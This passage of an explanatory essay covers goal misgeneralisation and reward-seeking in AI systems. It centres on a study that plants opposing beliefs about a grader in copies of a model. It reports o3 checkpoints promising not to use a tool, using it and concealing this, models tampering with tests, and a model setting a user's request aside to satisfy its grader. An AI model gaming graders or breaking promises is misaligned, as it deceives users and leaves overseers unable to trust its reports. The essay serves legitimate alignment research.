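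Overall, the model's average prediction error is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up the values of separate features. It closes about 89% of the gap between guessing and that best model. A version given only the last goal closes about 67%, so the first stage matters too. A version given both goals but not their order closes about 88%. Order has little effect on the overall result partly because it matters only for goals that share a feature, and half of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared none. Brown and Young add that their model may not capture the effect of order fully. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two, ignoring the order made more difference, raising the error from 0.185 to 0.202.

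### How far to trust the mazes

Brown and Young ran the training only once for each sequence of goals. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about random seeds, the patterns across many agents deserve more confidence than the preferences of any one agent. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of image-processing network, which earlier research had found to favour shape, and another network might favour something else. The goals were also very simple. An agent whose goal is to reach a cross has nothing to plan for once it gets there, and the value of a more complicated goal may not be the sum of the values of its parts.

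Some of these agents may not have had a goal at all. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The agent trained in a grid where the goal and some dangerous lava never moved. Its tree contained rules that were good enough for that one grid, but no general way of finding the goal. Training on varied grids produced a tree that solved them and was still readable. Nobody can read a large network in this way, so its engineers have to rely on tests.

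There is also evidence from language models that the order of training matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that followed instructions, refused requests and performed tasks about equally well. It reports that they still diverged under identical further training, depending on the last data they had seen before learning to follow instructions. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the order of later training stages matters too, but it measured what models can do rather than what they pursue.

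Varied training is the most obvious way to prevent goal misgeneralisation, and it worked in the mazes. *Physics of RL* gives a reason for caution, based on a simple mathematical model in which more diverse training makes an agent more likely to end up seeking reward. An agent that habitually goes to coins gets no reward in a maze where the reward is for reaching cheese, but an agent that works out what is rewarded and does it can succeed in both coin and cheese mazes. If real agents behave like the model, enough variety could rule out the intended goal, "go to the coin", as well as the unintended one, "go right".

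## Language models caught between instructions, users and graders

The corridor agent's makers wanted it to collect the coin and may have written this down, but the agent saw only two cell numbers. A language model usually does receive a description of its task, in a prompt written by a user or developer. However, the model's objective is not necessarily to do what the prompt says.

But training also scores the model's output, and the *grader*, the process that does the scoring, may check something other than what the prompt specifies. A grader can be a set of software tests, another AI system, or a model of what people approve of. Because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train language models, they may be able to work out what their grader checks, whereas a maze agent could only find by trial and error what correlated with reward.

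Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give a hand-picked example from a *checkpoint* of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy saved partway through training). The user asked for an odd number, but another part of the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model explicitly put the user's request aside in order to satisfy the grader.

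### Candidates for a language model's goal

The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027 lists six kinds of goal that an advanced AI system might end up with. A small example can show how they differ. Suppose a developer's written rules require a coding model to do what users ask and to be honest with them. A user asks for a function that rounds halves upwards, so that 2.5 becomes 3, but one of the grader's tests has an incorrect expected result of 2 for that input.

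| Candidate goal | What the model might do | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification, including the prompt | Round 2.5 to 3 and fail the test | Different wording |
| What the developers intended | Round 2.5 to 3 and point out the faulty test | Evidence that the developers meant something else |
| A distorted version of either | Round 2.5 to 2 and mention it in an obscure comment, which it counts as honesty | A stricter idea of honesty |
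| Reward | Round 2.5 to 2 | Learning that the grader checks something else |
| A proxy for reward, such as passing tests | Round 2.5 to 2, even if the test has no effect on its score | Removing the test |
| Something else, such as a habit from predicting Internet text | Write whatever programmers usually write | A prompt that resembles a different kind of text |

A written specification has the advantage of affecting training more directly than the developers' intentions do. Another AI system may read the rules and use them to score the model's answers, while the developers' intentions affect training mostly through what they write down. There may also be hundreds of developers who want different things. On the other hand, even a very long specification will be vague in places, and a capable model can often tell what the developers meant. AI 2027 points out that the model may understand their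 intentions well without adopting them as goals.

The main objection to both candidates resembles Christiano's reply to Turner. Wherever the grader rewards something other than following the rules, training should favour a model that tries to score well over one that follows its rules. But this argument depends on training containing such cases, and an accurate grader might leave very few. AI 2027 adds that people and organisations don't generally become obsessed with whatever reinforced their behaviour, except perhaps in cases like drug addiction. It is unclear what a reward-seeking model would do once there was no reward to get. It might still do whatever the old grader would have rewarded.

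Training could distort a model's goal because following some rules lowers its scores more than following others. A model can learn never to threaten users without becoming any less helpful. Refusing to take part in unethical schemes, as its rules also require, may lower its helpfulness scores. Training might then preserve the first rule and weaken the second. It might also loosen "Always be honest" into a rule that permits statements that are true but misleading.

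The usual argument for expecting a model to learn a proxy is that many goals would have earned a high reward in training. AI 2027 replies that the intended goal is one of them, so we need a further reason to expect the model to learn a different one.

A model could also combine several of these goals. In what AI 2027 calls a *weighted compromise*, it balances them in every context. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues different goals in different contexts, such as serving users in conversation and passing tests when it writes code. An experiment that correctly identifies the model's goal in coding could then be wrong about its goal everywhere else.

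### Why ordinary behaviour doesn't separate them

Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that earns a lot of reward without reference to its grader, as Turner thinks trained agents often do, is not reward-seeking in this sense. The definition includes a model that seeks the grader's approval only to protect some other goal, for instance because it expects developers to modify it if it scores badly.

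When users and developers want working code and the grader rewards it, a model that tries to satisfy any of them will write working code, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it is trying to satisfy. The training corridor has the same ambiguity, but there an agent that always goes right does badly once the coin is moved during training. The ambiguity is harder to remove for a language model, because one that correctly anticipates its grader does well in every training task, however many the developers add.

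A model's written reasoning can help show what it is aiming for. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader. Even when a model does mention a grader, its action may not match its reasoning.

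Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's findings about the internal activations of two models from 2026. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, an activation monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When researchers steered Claude Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation helps cause what the model does. The representation could still be a belief about what the grader checks rather than a desire to satisfy it, just as the cheese channels in the maze network may have encoded a belief about where the cheese was.

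A simpler test would state the grader's preference in the prompt and check whether the model follows it, but the results would be unreliable because capable models often recognise it as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference *because* it expected a grader to reward that choice, so siding with the user can be a way of pleasing the grader. OpenAI likewise reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

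### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what the model believes before the test begins. They train two copies of the same model on invented documents, in which the grader and some other authority want opposite things:

1. **Choose a harmless feature of code.** One example is whether text appears in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how a program runs.
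2. **Describe two fictional worlds.** In one, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores for single quotes while OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotes. In the other, they have swapped preferences.
3. **Generate documents from each world.** A language model writes memos, news articles, academic papers and so on, about 4,600 for each authority.
4. **Train one copy of the model on each world's documents**, by having it predict their text.
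5. **Give both copies the same coding tasks.** The tasks don't mention anybody's taste in quotation marks.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences. If they did, the copies might simply imitate the behaviour they had read about.

The measure compares how often the two copies use the feature. If R₁ is the rate of single quotes when the grader wants them and leadership doesn't, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are the other way round, the gap is

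Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

If the copies use single quotes in 80% and 30% of programs, the logarithms of the odds are 1.39 and −0.85. The gap is about 2.2, so the grader influences the model more than leadership does. The gap is 0 if both have equal influence, and negative if leadership has more. Højmark and colleagues use logarithms of odds because a feature that already appears in nearly every program can't become much more common, even if the grader strongly influences the model.

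The method failed when first tried with documents about only one authority. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain way of writing lists. It inferred that leadership must support EU law and began writing lists that way. Similarly, a model whose only objective is to help users might learn that a grader prefers single quotes and infer that users do too. If the documents give the two authorities conflicting preferences, the model can't assume that pleasing one pleases the other.

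In the corridor case, we couldn't tell an unintended goal from a false belief. Here the researchers supply the belief. If the documents have instilled it, we can infer which authority the model follows from a difference in behaviour between the copies.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified which authority each version had been trained to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about how to write lists, the version trained to please the grader followed the grader's preference, with a difference of 81 percentage points between the two copies.

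The version they had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version's training rather than to their measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and their other checks showed that this version had learned its preference least well. The explanation is plausible, and training had moved the model towards users. But they offered it after seeing the result, and it means that the sign of a small gap is weaker evidence than a change in the gap between two versions of a model.

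### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. They made 36 new copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of code, six pairs of authorities (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and two directions of disagreement.

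Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority opposed it. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming tasks and on one set of longer ones, but smaller and less certain on two others. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chance to remember them, but found that neither explained the trend adequately.

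Quotation marks are harmless, so another version of the experiment tested honesty. In the main test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model can then complete a programming task only by breaking its promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each copy of the model broke its promise.

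| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the two authorities' preferences roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise. It multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70.

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at about the same rate before it read the documents, so the 87% figure is not evidence that they taught it to. The copy that had read that leadership wanted the task completed and the grader wanted honesty broke its promise only 9% of the time. This result is more informative because it shows that the copy's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

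Both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than the original had. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more prominent, regardless of who was said to want it. Since both copies read about honesty, this shouldn't explain the difference between them. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed, showed the same pattern, with a small difference between the copies at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

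In another hand-picked transcript, a copy of the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail it if they didn't pass. It promised not to use the tool, used it, and didn't mention that it had broken its promise.

The results in these tasks are evidence that the late checkpoint's objective was neither to follow the written instruction nor to do what the developers wanted. They fit the hypothesis that it sought reward, but they can't show whether it valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also don't show what it would do in an ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some inputs and not others, so an if-else compromise remains possible.

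### A habit of cheating or an interest in the grader

Some models learn to pass tests without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than it had seen from any other public model in its standard set-up. A model that cheats may be seeking reward, but it could also be cheating out of habit. If one trick has always worked, training can reinforce it without the model representing a grader at all.

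The same method can help distinguish these. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. Højmark and colleagues taught copies of these models, and of the originals, conflicting beliefs about how the grader wanted lists written. They then averaged the difference between copies over three comparisons, with users, leadership and EU law:

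- In gpt-oss-120b, the difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points before the training in cheating and 86 after it.
- In Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before and 15 after.

A habit of tampering with tests doesn't explain why a model would write its lists differently, and the documents never mentioned tampering. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader's preferences in general. Redwood's researchers had already formed the impression, without using the measure, that this model picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

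Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this failed replication. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up doesn't suit it. Even in their own experiments, copies that could answer direct questions about the documents sometimes failed to recall them while working. But their evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from one run of one family of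 models, so even a single failed replication means we can't assume the rise happens everywhere.

The study has other limitations. Most of the tasks were short. The documents about one authority may have been more believable than those about another, although this couldn't explain a change between checkpoints given the same documents. The method also assumes that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the copies with the original models on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

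Finally, the method can only compare candidates that researchers think to include. A model that follows the grader rather than leadership might follow something else even more closely, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness has the same limitation, since it ranks only the goals an observer has listed.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the answers

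Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about the grader but kept the instructions the same. Developers can also change the instructions during training while still reinforcing the same answers.

In the rounding example, the user asks for 2.5 to be rounded to 3, but the grader rewards code that rounds it to 2. Rewarding the model for ignoring the user may strengthen a general tendency to ignore users. Suppose the developers can't find the faulty test, but change the training prompt to "Make the tests pass, even where they contradict the request". The grader still rewards the same code, but that code now follows the instructions, so training can raise the model's score without making it less obedient.

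This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests it on models that learn to write insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves harmfully in situations unrelated to code. In the inoculated version, the researchers trained the model with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They then tested the model with no system prompt, and with one that described it as helpful, honest and harmless. It did not show emergent misalignment in either case.

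Two firms with different purposes could end up with identical corridor agents because neither purpose was part of the agents' training. But when developers write a purpose into a language model's training prompts, the model learns from it too. To predict what the model will learn, we then need to know both which answers training reinforces and what the model had been told to do when it gave them.

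But the inoculated models had still learned the harmful behaviour. The researchers could bring it back quite easily with prompts such as "You are evil". That alone might not mean much, since a model that had never seen insecure code might also play along with such a prompt. The results with two other prompts are more revealing. "You write insecure code" brought the behaviour back to some degree, and "You write secure code" also elicited it, even though nobody would use that prompt to ask for malice.

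The model seems to have learned an if-else compromise, something like "behave harmfully when the prompt resembles the training prompt". Prompts could count as similar without having the same meaning as the instruction. An engineer who tested the model only with ordinary prompts would have missed its harmful tendency, because training had tied it to a condition that the tests didn't include.

Højmark and colleagues see inoculation as a partial remedy for a wider problem, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues' (2025) finding that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can cause emergent misalignment. On Højmark and colleagues' account, such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly. Inoculation reduces the difference between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards, so the model has less to separate. They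 add that undesirable generalisation can remain, citing *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), which describes how common remedies can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it.

For inoculation, developers also need to know roughly what unwanted behaviour their training reinforces, so that they can write a prompt that asks for it. If they could identify every faulty test, they could correct the tests instead.

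### What varied training favours

Varied training helped in the mazes because an agent with the wrong goal had high regret in some levels. But a competent reward-seeker gets the best available score from its grader in every training task, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues' search for high-regret levels would find nothing to correct.

Variety may even encourage reward-seeking, as it does in the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*.

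Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes, divided equally between environments. If a trick works in only one environment, the agent practises it only there, whereas it practises a general strategy everywhere. We can assume that an episode in another environment teaches the agent a tenth as much about the general strategy as an episode in the trick's environment.

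| Number of environments | Practice for a local trick | Effective practice for a general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 episodes | 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 10 episodes | 10 + 999 = 1,009 |

With the same total amount of training, the agent practises the general strategy about twice as much as the local trick when there are 10 environments, and about a hundred times as much when there are 1,000.

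In the more detailed model in *Physics of RL*, even if a system very rarely reasons about reward at the start of training, adding enough environments can make such reasoning dominate by the end. This mainly requires that reasoning about reward gives better results on average at the start, and that skill at it transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a system when it reasons about reward, which the post describes as unrealistic.

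Whether real training works like this is an empirical question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, and tests the framework on different training set-ups and models.

One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that working across many environments doesn't make a strategy reward-seeking. Arithmetic is useful almost everywhere too, and so is following instructions. A model told to "fetch the cheese" in one maze and "fetch the coin" in another can succeed in both without taking its grader into account. Training across varied environments therefore tends to favour general strategies over ones that work in only a few places, but it doesn't favour pleasing the grader over following instructions as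 long as the two lead to the same answers.

Following the instructions and following the grader lead to different answers when the grader makes a mistake. If 1% of tests are faulty, a model that always follows the instructions can pass at most 99% of them, while one that follows the grader can pass them all. That small advantage could accumulate over a long training run. But as Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed for rare exceptions in mazes, training may stop while a model is still slightly below the best possible score, and then either strategy could remain.

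Whether a model tries both strategies also matters. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward function can evaluate only the behaviour and motivations that a model explores during training. If the model never reasons about its grader, training can't reinforce that reasoning, even if it would have led to high reward. Models that start with different habits of reasoning might therefore develop different goals from the same tasks and grader. This could partly explain why o3's checkpoints turned towards the grader and Olmo 3 did not, though the two models also differed in their training tasks and amount of training.
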